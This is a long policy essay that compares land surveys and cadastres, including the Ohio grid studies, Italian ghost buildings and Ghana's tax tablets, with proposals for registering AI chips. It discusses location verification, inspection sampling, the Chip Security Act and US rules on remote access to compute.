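Libecap and Lueck give the example of an address in the south-west quarter of the north-west quarter of Section 8, Township 22 North, Range 4 West, Fifth Principal Meridian. It is easiest to read from the end. The grid is measured from the Fifth Principal Meridian and its baseline. Township 22 North is in the twenty-second row of townships, 126 to 132 miles north of the baseline. Range 4 West is the fourth column, 18 to 24 miles west of the meridian. Section 8 is in the township's second row from the north and second column from the west. The north-west quarter of the section has 160 acres, and the south-west quarter of that has 40. On a perfect grid, the south-west corner of these 40 acres would be 130.5 miles north of the baseline and 23 miles west of the meridian. The real grid is less exact because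 meridians converge towards the pole and early surveyors made mistakes.

The quarters come out as round numbers because of a measuring chain that the English mathematician Edmund Gunter introduced in 1620. The chain was 66 feet long, or four poles of 16.5 feet, and ten square chains make an acre. A mile is 80 chains, so a section is 80 × 80 = 6,400 square chains, or 640 acres. Halving each side twice leaves 20 × 20 = 400 square chains, or 40 acres. Libecap, Lueck and O’Grady (2011), in *Large-Scale Institutional Changes*, credit the chain with helping to make the 16.5-foot pole a general standard among surveyors.

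The address is both an identifier and a measurement, and a buyer in New York could read it without knowing anyone in the district. But it leaves out much of what a farmer would like to know, including any streams, whereas the Virginia description mentions one.

### Two systems side by side in Ohio

Ohio has both systems for reasons that had little to do with the land. Virginia claimed a large part of the region under its colonial charter. When it gave up most of this claim after the Revolutionary War, it kept 4.2 million acres between the Scioto and Little Miami rivers for its veterans. This area, the Virginia Military District, came under Virginia's law in 1784, so it used metes and bounds. A year later, the Land Ordinance applied the grid to the federal land around it.

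Libecap and Lueck study 39 counties, of which 13 lie at least half inside the district and 26 surround it. The two groups had similar soil, terrain and streams, and their landowners were the same age on average, so later differences plausibly come from how people divided the land.

| Outcome | Metes and bounds, compared with the grid |
|---|---|
| Disputes over boundaries and titles | 12.54 per 1,000 parcels against 0.71, or almost 18 times as many |
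| Roads | Density about 24 percent lower |
| Conveyances (transfers of land) | Nearly 50 percent fewer |
| Mortgages | No clear difference |
| Land value per acre | 10 to 21 percent lower |

The dispute figures cover cases that reached the Ohio Supreme Court in the nineteenth century, and they compare the district with the rest of Ohio, not just the neighbouring counties. That works out to about 86 cases in the district and 44 elsewhere, although the rest of the state had nine times as many parcels. Disputes about where a boundary ran were about four times as common in the district. Disputes about whether a claim or survey was valid were more than 30 times as common, and they account for most of the gap.

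Much of the trouble came from people claiming land before it was surveyed. A veteran, or whoever had bought the veteran's warrant, picked out land in the district, marked trees around it, filed a description and then hired a surveyor. Claimants could split their allotment into several plots to take only the best land, and some moved their markers when they found better land nearby. Some surveyors deliberately recorded claims vaguely to gain an advantage over latecomers. In an 1827 case about two claims to the same land, the court found one side's corner markers too indefinite, and its opinion ruled out any attempt to "change a sugar-tree to a hickory, or an ash to a beech".

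Errors also spread from one parcel to the next. In *Porter v. Robb*, an Ohio case of 1835, Stephenson's land began at Dandridge's line, Waters's at Stephenson's and Crawford's at Waters's. The county surveyor found that Dandridge's line was twenty poles (330 feet) too far up the creek, which put the other three out of place. The EU's one-third rule for modified AI models has a similar weakness, since a wrong compute figure for the original model makes every later calculation wrong.

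The grid's advantage was coordination, which no single farmer could have supplied. Farmers in the district chose sensible shapes for their parcels. On flat ground many were close to square, which is cheap to fence and easy to plough. But groups of parcels faced in different directions and left odd slivers of land where they met. Even after veterans' claims ran out in 1852, 76,735 acres remained unclaimed. Roads in the district had to cut across people's land, whereas in the grid they could follow shared property lines.

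Across the townships, land in the district was worth about 13 percent less per acre, or 10 percent less after allowing for its sparser roads. The figure of 21 percent comes from farms in Warren County, which the district's boundary divides, and Libecap and Lueck suspect that swampland on the metes-and-bounds side inflates it. The published version, *The Demarcation of Land and the Role of Coordinating Property Institutions* (Libecap and Lueck, 2011), adds that the effects on land values persisted into the twenty-first century.

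Ohio probably gives the records-first thesis its best support on timing, because federal land there was surveyed before it was sold. But the two areas differed both in whether the survey came before the sale and in how people described their parcels, so the study can't separate the benefit of clear descriptions from the benefit of settling boundaries before anyone had an interest in moving them.

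### What the grid cost

None of these figures subtracts the cost of the survey, and Libecap and Lueck have no data on it. In their model, a government that chooses the grid gets more valuable land, saves settlers the expense of marking out their own parcels and avoids years of disputes. But it pays for the whole survey in advance and loses whatever the land would have produced while settlers waited for it. The grid is therefore most attractive to someone who controls a large area, can survey it quickly and cares about the distant future.

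The US government fitted this description well, since it owned the land and wanted to sell it for revenue. So did the Holland Land Company, which used a grid to resell 3.3 million acres in western New York. Libecap and colleagues find a similar pattern in Britain's temperate colonies. Authorities were less likely to adopt a central survey where it would be slow or they could not easily keep settlers out. In rugged country they tended to choose a planned system with irregular parcels, because laying out square parcels across hills and ravines is expensive.

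Survey systems are hard to change once they are in use. Farmland in the old district has kept its metes and bounds for more than two centuries, even though neighboring land in the grid was worth more. Converting it would require new fences, and some owners could lose their best ground. An AI register that starts with a badly chosen unit could also be hard to change once companies have rights and duties under it.

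### Finding buildings and finding people

Clear records let a tax office send a bill, but they do not guarantee that anyone will pay it. Two recent studies show what happens when a government improves its records and then uses them.

Italian officials compared aerial photographs with cadastral maps to find "ghost buildings", which existed on the ground but not in the record. The photographs provided an independent check, which any estimate of the record's coverage needs. *Ghost-House Busters* (Casaburi and Troiano, 2016) reports that re-election of local incumbents was 4.8 percent higher in towns where the programme was one standard deviation more intense (a typical amount by which towns differed). Local government spending also rose, and people who had not evaded tax benefited. The election result is encouraging for enforcement, because catching evaders could have lost politicians votes.

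A photograph shows a roof but not who owns it. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Parliament under pressure on ghost properties* describes a proposed amendment to an Italian budget bill that set out how to find the owner and tax the building. Estimates at the time put the number of irregular cases at about four million. The tax agency would write to the holder listed in the cadastre, who could reply with facts the agency did not know. Otherwise the holder would have seven months to update the record. After that, the agency would assign the building a presumed value, starting from the highest rate in the area, and add penalties. A high presumed value gives the owner a reason to supply the correct one. An AI regulator could likewise assign a high presumed figure, with penalties, to developers who fail to report their compute.

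The agency's letters seem to prompt even owners who don't receive one to update their property records. In April 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Bonus e case fantasma, le verifiche fanno volare gli aggiornamenti catastali* reported that updates to the cadastre had risen by 25 percent since the agency began a new round of letters in 2025. The rise included updates from owners who had received no letter, and it came while construction was shrinking. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the rise the letters caused. *Le case fantasma non sfuggono all'Intelligenza artificiale* (Vinciguerra, 2026) reported that by October the agency was preparing another 20,000 letters to owners whom an AI system had found by matching photographs to maps.

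In *Technology and Tax Capacity* (2022), Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues surveyed all 216 of Ghana's local governments and found that in the average district only 27 percent of properties had a number on a named street. Collectors delivered 43 percent of property tax bills, and owners paid 30 percent of the bills they received. Only about a fifth of the local governments took defaulters to court.

The researchers then ran an experiment in the municipality of La Nkwantanang Madina, described in the International Growth Centre's *The promise and pitfall of technology*. They randomly assigned half the tax collectors to the old manual system and gave the other half tablets with digital maps showing where each property was. Every collector had a randomly assigned area and a stack of bills of similar average value. Both groups therefore had a list of who owed what, but only the tablet group had digital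 help finding these people.

By the end of the campaign, the collectors with tablets had delivered 27 percent more bills and collected 103 percent more tax. The increase in tax is surprising, since a better map does not obviously make people more willing to pay. Surveys found no change in people's attitudes to tax or in their views of the government's ability to enforce it.

Dzansi and colleagues think the tablets helped largely by changing how collectors used their time. Collectors with tablets spent less time looking for houses, so they could go back to households and learn who had money and understood the tax, which the tablets did not show. They could then concentrate on the people most likely to pay. In the researchers' model, fitted to the 27 percent rise in deliveries, collections rise by 77 percent, but by only 46 percent if collectors divide their time as they did before.

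The tablets did not make collection more honest. An earlier small pilot had raised collections by 75 percent, and the International Growth Centre's *Technology and local tax capacity* attributed part of the gain to less leakage, meaning money lost before it reaches the government. But in the later experiment, bribes, if anything, increased in the areas with tablets, where a collector who could find every house could also find more people to ask for a bribe.

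### A survey without its tax, and taxes without a survey

A government can complete a huge survey and never use it for its purpose, as Spain did in the eighteenth century. In 1749 King Ferdinand VI ordered an inquiry into the wealth of Castile on the advice of his minister, the Marquis of Ensenada. Ensenada wanted to replace a complicated set of taxes on sales and consumption with a single tax proportional to each person's income. Over the next few years, officials put forty questions to about 15,000 towns and villages. They took declarations from householders, checked them with local experts and read the results aloud so that neighbours could object.

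Historians still use this survey, known as the Catastro de Ensenada, but Castile never levied the single tax. Ensenada fell from power in 1754, and nobles and clergy had privileges to defend, political problems that more careful measurement would not have solved. King Charles III ordered the tax into effect in 1770, when the figures were well out of date, and his government then abandoned it.

Opponents of a tax can also act earlier, by influencing the land records used to assess it. The political scientist Mariano Sánchez-Talanquer argues in *One-Eyed State* (2020) that political interests shape what these records contain. For example, a landowner with influence over the local assessor may not need to defeat a tax in the capital if the valuation of the estate stays thirty years out of date. Giving surveyors more money will not necessarily fix a record that somebody wanted left out of date.

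England taxed land for centuries without a national cadastral map. It had an early written cadastre, the Domesday Book, which William the Conqueror ordered about 20 years after he invaded in 1066. Cazier describes it as a survey of the land with its owners and the extent, nature and value of their holdings. Later governments did not keep it up to date. From 1698 Parliament set how much land tax each county had to raise, and local commissioners, who were mostly landowners themselves, divided it up. Each county's share stayed much the same as its wealth changed, so the tax became increasingly unfair, but it kept bringing in money. Yet people in Britain paid far more tax per head than the colonists in well-surveyed Massachusetts.

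England's example shows that a state can tax land without mapping it first, though England still relied on records. Parishes kept lists of names and sums. Excise officers, who collected duties on goods such as beer, measured brewers' vats and wrote down the results. Brewers are much easier to keep track of than every field, and excise came to raise more than the land tax.

England could also do without a cadastre because its land tax was unambitious. Each county owed a fixed sum, and local gentlemen only had to agree on a rough way to divide it, whereas Ensenada's tax would have required knowing each household's income. This fits Scott's weaker claim that the more a state tries to do, the more legibility it needs.

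Libecap and colleagues point out that Britain had no central arrangement for aligning property boundaries or preventing overlapping claims, so landowners had to bargain with each other. Buyers relied on bundles of old deeds. Compulsory registration of title did not cover all of England and Wales until 1990.

### Who pays for legibility

In seventeenth-century Ireland, a survey helped a government take people's land. In 1642, the English Parliament raised money to put down a rebellion there by promising investors 2.5 million acres that no one had yet measured. After Oliver Cromwell's conquest, the government also owed soldiers land in place of wages. William Petty, an army physician, agreed to measure the confiscated estates.

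Petty divided the work into simple tasks and trained about a thousand people, many of them soldiers, to do them. In 1655 and 1656 they measured the land with chains and set it down on maps, which is why historians call the project the Down Survey. They relied on local people to point out the boundaries. Catholics owned about three-fifths of Ireland's land in 1641 and only about a fifth in 1688.

Here the decision to confiscate came before the survey. An army could drive people off their land without a map, but without the survey the government would have struggled to turn a promise of so many acres into particular estates that a soldier could occupy or sell. The survey was accurate for its time, which made the confiscation easier to carry out.

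The Ohio study cannot detect this kind of loss because it compares land on the two sides of the district's boundary, and Native Americans lost the land on both. The higher land values measure the grid's benefit to later landowners.

Scott argues that simplified records can do harm even when nobody is planning a confiscation. The British East India Company wanted a reliable taxpayer for each estate in Bengal, so in 1793 it fixed the land revenue permanently and made the zamindars, who had collected it, responsible for paying it. Because they were recorded as the taxpayers, the zamindars became full owners who could sell and bequeath the land, and the cultivators under them lost customary rights.

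Scott's best-known example is forestry. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony drew up tables of how much timber different kinds of tree would yield. They then replanted the forests to match the tables, often with a single species, such as Norway spruce, in straight rows. The first generation of trees grew very well. The second did much worse, with yields down by 20 to 30 percent in some places, because the new forest did not build up the soil as the old mixed forest had. The tables left out insects, fungi and dead wood, as well as the grazing and firewood that peasants had taken from the forest.

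The foresters did most of this damage by rebuilding the forest to fit the record, which they did not have to do. Scott attributes the worst outcomes to cases where a powerful state with a grand plan faces a society too weak to resist. The Ghanaian tablets also reduced a neighbourhood to a few facts about each property, but the collectors used them to go and talk to people, and so learned some of the detail that the record left out.

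### Maps made by the people who live there

People who stand to lose from an official map can sometimes respond with one of their own. Nancy Lee Peluso, who studies the politics of forests, introduced the term counter-mapping in *Whose Woods Are These?* (1995), a paper about Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. The Indonesian government had classified most of the region as state forest. Its planning maps showed zones for logging and conservation but left out villagers' customary claims. Villagers sketched the places they used and claimed, with help from activists and foreign experts. Some projects combined the sketches with satellite positioning to make maps that could be laid over the government's.

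These maps put the villagers' claims into a form that the forestry officials already used, as Siam's rulers had done with their own claims against the British and French. Peluso also saw drawbacks. Customary claims could attach to particular trees or forest products and change over time, but a mapped boundary turned them into fixed claims to an area. Villages that had managed with vague limits had to decide where one ended and the next began. Mapping also took money and technical skill, so a village without outside help could be left without a map while its neighbours had one.

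## Registers of chips and data centres

Land is fairly easy to register because it stays in place, one farmer's use of a field keeps others out, and any surveyor can measure it. Compute comes closer to having these properties than the other inputs to an AI model. A chip doing one company's work cannot do another's at the same time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) contrasts compute with data and algorithms, which anyone can easily copy once they are published.

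The paper gives four reasons why governments could use compute to govern AI. Large amounts of it are detectable, owners can exclude people from using it, engineers can quantify it, and only a few companies supply it. These reasons were convincing in early 2024, but some have held up better than others since.

### How far compute still resembles land

Large-scale compute is still detectable. Developers train the most capable models on tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields and need a lot of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. An owner could hide one underground, at considerable extra cost. Telling which data centres are used for AI is a more common difficulty, because most large ones do ordinary computing, such as hosting websites, and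 a photograph of the roof does not show which kind of chip is inside.

Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it by unplugging it, but governments have found exclusion harder. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them there. Chinese companies could also legally rent the same chips in other countries until November 2026.

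Computing hardware is still easy to quantify, because chips can be counted and their makers publish their speeds. US export law rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It is harder to measure how much compute a particular training run used.

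The supply chain was extremely concentrated when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that data centres use for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. ASML still has no rival for those machines. But Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, and Huawei designs chips that Chinese factories make. A register that relied on reports from Nvidia and TSMC would miss Huawei's chips, which are mostly in China, the country that US officials worry about most.

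Chips also differ from land in that they fit in a suitcase and become obsolete within years, so a chip register is more like a car register than a cadastre. The data centre is the closest thing to a parcel, because nobody can move the building or its power supply. Some dangerous models may need little compute. Sastry and colleagues note that narrow models, built for one kind of task, can have harmful abilities without using much of it, and that better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a given ability.

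### How a chip register would work

No international chip register exists. Sastry and colleagues describe one in which the factory would give each advanced chip a unique identifier, and every producer, seller and reseller would have to report each transfer. Auditors would then search the ledger for missing chips and find out who is liable.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes 10,000 chips, and a server maker builds them into 1,250 servers of eight chips each. The server maker reports selling 500 servers to a distributor in Singapore, and the distributor confirms that they arrived. The distributor then reports selling 375 to a cloud company in Malaysia and 125 to a reseller. The cloud company confirms its purchase and declares the address of its data centre. The reseller says it has sold its 125 servers, but nobody reports buying them. The authority can start looking for the missing 1,000 chips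 with the reseller, the last confirmed holder.

This works only if the two sides of a sale don't cooperate to deceive the authority. A smuggler who sets up a company in Malaysia can confirm a purchase, declare a plausible address and send the servers to Shenzhen, and the ledger would still balance. So somebody has to check that the chips are at their registered addresses.

A serial number printed on a case is easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues suggest looking into physically unclonable functions, which use tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint for each chip, but say nobody has settled how to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip. They are less concerned about "ghost chips" that never enter the register, because factories for advanced chips are extremely difficult to build. Officials could also look for undeclared output by checking a factory's purchases of materials.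 Land records had no equivalent, because land has no point of production where officials could check output.

The closest thing to a chip register in operation is Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that Nvidia introduced in 2025 to let customers prove the identity and location of their chips. It uses server data and signal travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the records are used in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia did not say when the requirement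 would begin, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, all owned by customers who had chosen to use it. Smugglers are presumably rare among these customers, so coverage is probably lowest where it would be most useful. Making the tool compulsory should help. Some companies also have a reason to join other than fear of punishment. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a manager at an American server company with customers in Malaysia. The manager would gladly promise to use the tool if it helped them get approval to buy chips.

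### What a fast reply proves

To check a chip's location by signal delay, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the answer back, while the server times the exchange. The number is random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer the server limits how far away it can be. If the answer arrives after a time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip is at most *v* × *t* / 2 away, because the signal has to go there and back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away by fibre. A cheat might use a radio link, on which signals travel at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, so the guaranteed limit is 1,500 km.

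If the server is in Singapore, this answer rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer, however good its connection.

A slow answer proves much less. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Malaysia on a badly routed network. The check can show that a chip is near the server, but not that it is far away. An authority therefore needs servers close to the places where chips are supposed to be, and it can narrow down a chip's location by combining the maximum distances calculated from several servers.

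Even then, the result is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported by Voltgrid News. A signal covers that distance and returns in about a third of a millisecond, so a small network delay greatly affects the result. Twenty miles is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state just across a narrow strait, which also has many data centres.

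*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judges this method much harder to fake than satellite positioning, though less precise. It also judges that a version needing only new software is feasible and relatively cheap. But the method depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a cheap device near the server and use the chip itself anywhere. A failure to answer is also ambiguous, because the chip might be switched off, broken or smuggled.

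IAPS recommends combining the check with a central chip registry. The check shows roughly where a chip is, and an official needs the register to know where it is supposed to be. Neither record shows what the chip is doing or for whom. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, whose location would be the same whether it was running regional services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

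### How many chips an inspector has to look at

Inspectors can also visit the data centre, and they don't have to check every chip. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and 1 percent of them are missing. If an inspector picks a serial number at random and asks to see that chip, there is a 99 percent chance that it is in place. The chance that 300 random picks are all in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one chip is missing.

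The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of chips. Three hundred checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000, provided the same share is missing. Detecting a smaller missing share takes many more checks.

| Share of chips missing | Chance of finding a gap with 300 checks | With 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 26 percent | 95 percent |
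| 0.01 percent | 3 percent | 26 percent |

The calculation assumes that the inspector picks each chip independently, which may be inconvenient. Opening 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each would be quicker and would cover about the same number of chips (304), but smugglers often move whole servers. If 1 percent of the servers are missing, an inspector who picks 38 of them has only a 32 percent chance of noticing.

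The company must also have no time to prepare. With a week's notice, it could borrow servers from elsewhere to fill the gaps, although checking each chip's identifier would make this harder. Sampling the declared stock also can't reveal chips that the company never declared.

Nuclear inspectors have used similar methods for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency requires operators of nuclear plants to keep accounts of their nuclear material. Inspectors take the opening stock, add receipts, subtract shipments and compare the result with the material on site. A data centre could account for its chips in the same way. If it started the year with 10,000 chips, received 2,000 and shipped 500, it should have 11,500. If inspectors counted only 11,400, it would have to explain what happened to the other 100.

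Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they can be counted one by one, so an honest operator's records should balance exactly. A plant that handles plutonium in solutions and powders can't measure it perfectly, and its records show small discrepancies even when the operator is honest.

The comparison with plutonium fails for the kinds of misuse the authority is trying to prevent. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a bomb could be made, so inspectors know how small a loss they need to detect. There is no equivalent number of chips. A thief has to remove plutonium to use it, whereas a company in a prohibited country can use a chip over the internet while the chip stays in its declared rack. And once someone has trained a model, they can copy its weights, so recovering the chips would not undo the training.

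Nuclear inspectors also have a legal right to enter, because countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No treaty gives anyone a similar right to inspect chips. Despite its right to inspect, the IAEA missed Iraq's secret programme to enrich uranium until after the Gulf War of 1991, because its inspectors had been checking the material that Iraq declared. The agency later obtained wider powers to look for undeclared activity, and a chip inspectorate would need similar powers.

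### Where the smuggling estimate comes from

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by CSET, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Tavenner attributes the figure only to "one estimate", but the interview explains the evidence behind such numbers.

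Estimates of AI chip smuggling start with detected cases. US indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes some of the journalism, including a New York Times report on a vendor in Shenzhen who was arranging a shipment worth more than $100 million. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, have built statistical models to estimate the total.

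The models depend on an assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected. If half is undetected, the total is twice the detected amount, and if 90 percent is, the total is ten times that amount. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The figure of 450,000 for two years is compatible with this range, but the range is so wide that almost any figure would be. The estimates support the conclusion that smuggling is substantial, but they are too uncertain to show whether enforcement has improved from one year to the next.

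The estimates are uncertain largely because no chip register exists. A register with good coverage would replace much of this guesswork, because officials could count the chips that failed to respond. However, the export controls have been in force since 2022, and prosecutors have brought cases without a register, relying on shipping and licence data, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers abroad.

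### CSET's comparison of the methods

*Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five kinds of location check. Three are inspections, done in person, by video or by having owners mail in their chips. The other two are inventory software and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, analysis of the networks a chip connects to, and signal delay.

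In their view, an effective method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They find that only in-person inspections and signal delay currently meet all four criteria. The others are not secure enough, and some have further weaknesses. A video inspection, for instance, depends on trusting that the camera shows the right room.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. The result is strong, but it depends on the range of scenarios the researchers thought plausible. They still want inspectors as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results. They expect location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it. Nobody can know in advance how many smugglers the extra cost would deter.

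The leads could help BIS a good deal, because it has few staff for the size of its task. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. The tablets in Ghana helped tax collectors in a similar way, by cutting the time they spent looking for houses.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. The Senate bill would have required "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. These could include periodic location checks through a server, export certificates, and software that authenticates the chip through attestation, in which the chip proves its identity cryptographically. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence that someone had diverted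 or tampered with a chip.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department more choice. Its definition, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, covers mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware as well as physical ones, such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's premises. Any one of about four options would be enough, including location checks by signal delay. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

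Rehman, who says they have no legal experience, sensibly objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare. Rehman also thinks a year is far too long. But Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide for policymakers, treats about a year as the standard for near-term feasibility. The deadline therefore seems defensible if officials use the time to build something that works.

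Chip companies opposed the bill, arguing among other things that tracking would not work at scale, since chips sit inside servers that may pass through several owners, and that any built-in control could help hackers. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no "kill switches" or back doors, shortly after Chinese regulators summoned the company to ask whether its chips contained them. Location checks do not require a way to switch a chip off, but foreign customers may not trust an American company's assurance that its chips have none.

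It has become hard to argue that tracking chips is infeasible. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a supporter of the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. Later that month, Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement for neoclouds. This suggests that the industry expressed stronger doubts in public than its engineers held, though it does not show that tracking works against a determined smuggler.

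In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach them. At a Senate hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text of the defence bill.

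Faisal describes the provision as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips shipped abroad. CSET judged inventory software not secure enough, so if the final law lets exporters choose either one, they could comply with a method that a competent smuggler can defeat. The law would then produce a register with the same weakness as the Stolypin farm records, whose boundaries nobody compared with the fields.

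### Counting data centres from outside

Researchers can count compute without a register. Epoch AI has used company announcements, news reports and other public sources to compile a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power.

Epoch AI estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity at that time. Its compilers could estimate the missing share, which is unusual for an inventory, because chip sales provide a separate estimate of the total. The missing systems are unlikely to be a random sample, since companies that want investors' attention announce their supercomputers, while others, especially in China, have reasons not to disclose theirs.

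A second Epoch AI dataset uses satellite images and building permits to track individual data centres. Analysts estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, and from that how much power the chips could use. At its launch in November 2025, the dataset covered about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered.

Each step of the estimate adds error. Colossus used about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, counting cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a building with 150 megawatts of cooling would hold 100,000 chips, but only 50,000 if the chips were newer and needed twice the power. The analyst also can't tell from above whether the racks are full. An outside survey can therefore help find a large undeclared site, as the Italian photographs revealed ghost buildings, but it can't show that 1,000 chips have been removed from a site.

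Companies could instead report their sites. In October 2023, a US executive order required companies with potential large-scale computing clusters to tell the government where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting requirement was easy to create and abolish because it depended on one president's order.

### Who is renting the chips

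Even a complete list of chips and their addresses would leave out most of the people who use them, because AI developers usually rent chips from a cloud provider and work remotely. One option that Sastry and colleagues explore, without endorsing it as a policy, is "know your customer" checks like those at banks. A provider would identify its large customers and report very large uses of compute to a regulator.

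Providers already have much of the necessary information, because they bill customers by the hour for each chip. They may also be able to tell training from everyday use without reading a customer's data, since a model that serves the public needs constant internet traffic and a training run mostly does not. If an AI system caused serious harm, a regulator could ask the provider to shut it down and say who had been running it. But a central file of this information would be very attractive to spies and competitors. Sastry and colleagues also suggest exempting small customers to protect their privacy.

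For a long time, US export rules did not require such checks. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling access to computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closed this route. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries.

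Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing a large amount of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, which equals about 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one.

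The rule makes customer records much more important, since nobody can apply it without knowing who owns the customer. But such records are likely to fail in some cases. A company that rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers uses 2,100 in total but stays under the threshold at each, and no single provider would see the total. A customer can also hide its parent behind a chain of shell companies. Because the duty depends on what the exporter knows, an exporter might prefer not to ask, although US export law counts deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge.

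Some of the burden falls on honest customers. The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. The manager Martin interviewed said that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance.

### Which governments gain authority

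A chip register can help a government only if it has some control over the chips. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins, found that the largest cloud companies offered AI chips for rent in only about thirty countries. "Compute North" countries hosted the powerful chips suited to training models. "Compute South" countries had mainly older or weaker chips, which are more useful for running existing models. All other countries, which the paper calls "Compute Deserts", hosted neither kind.

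The study leaves out chips that companies and governments keep for their own use, so a country without public cloud chips may still have private ones. But computing power is even more concentrated in Epoch AI's dataset, where the United States had about 75 percent of the total in 2025 and China had 15 percent.

A state that hosts a data centre can send inspectors there, demand its records or cut off its power. This is territorial jurisdiction of the kind Ford describes. But the November rule's control on data centres applies worldwide and depends on where a customer or its parent company is headquartered, so two tenants of the same building in Malaysia can fall under different American rules. This resembles the older arrangement in which a priest and his neighbour answered to different courts.

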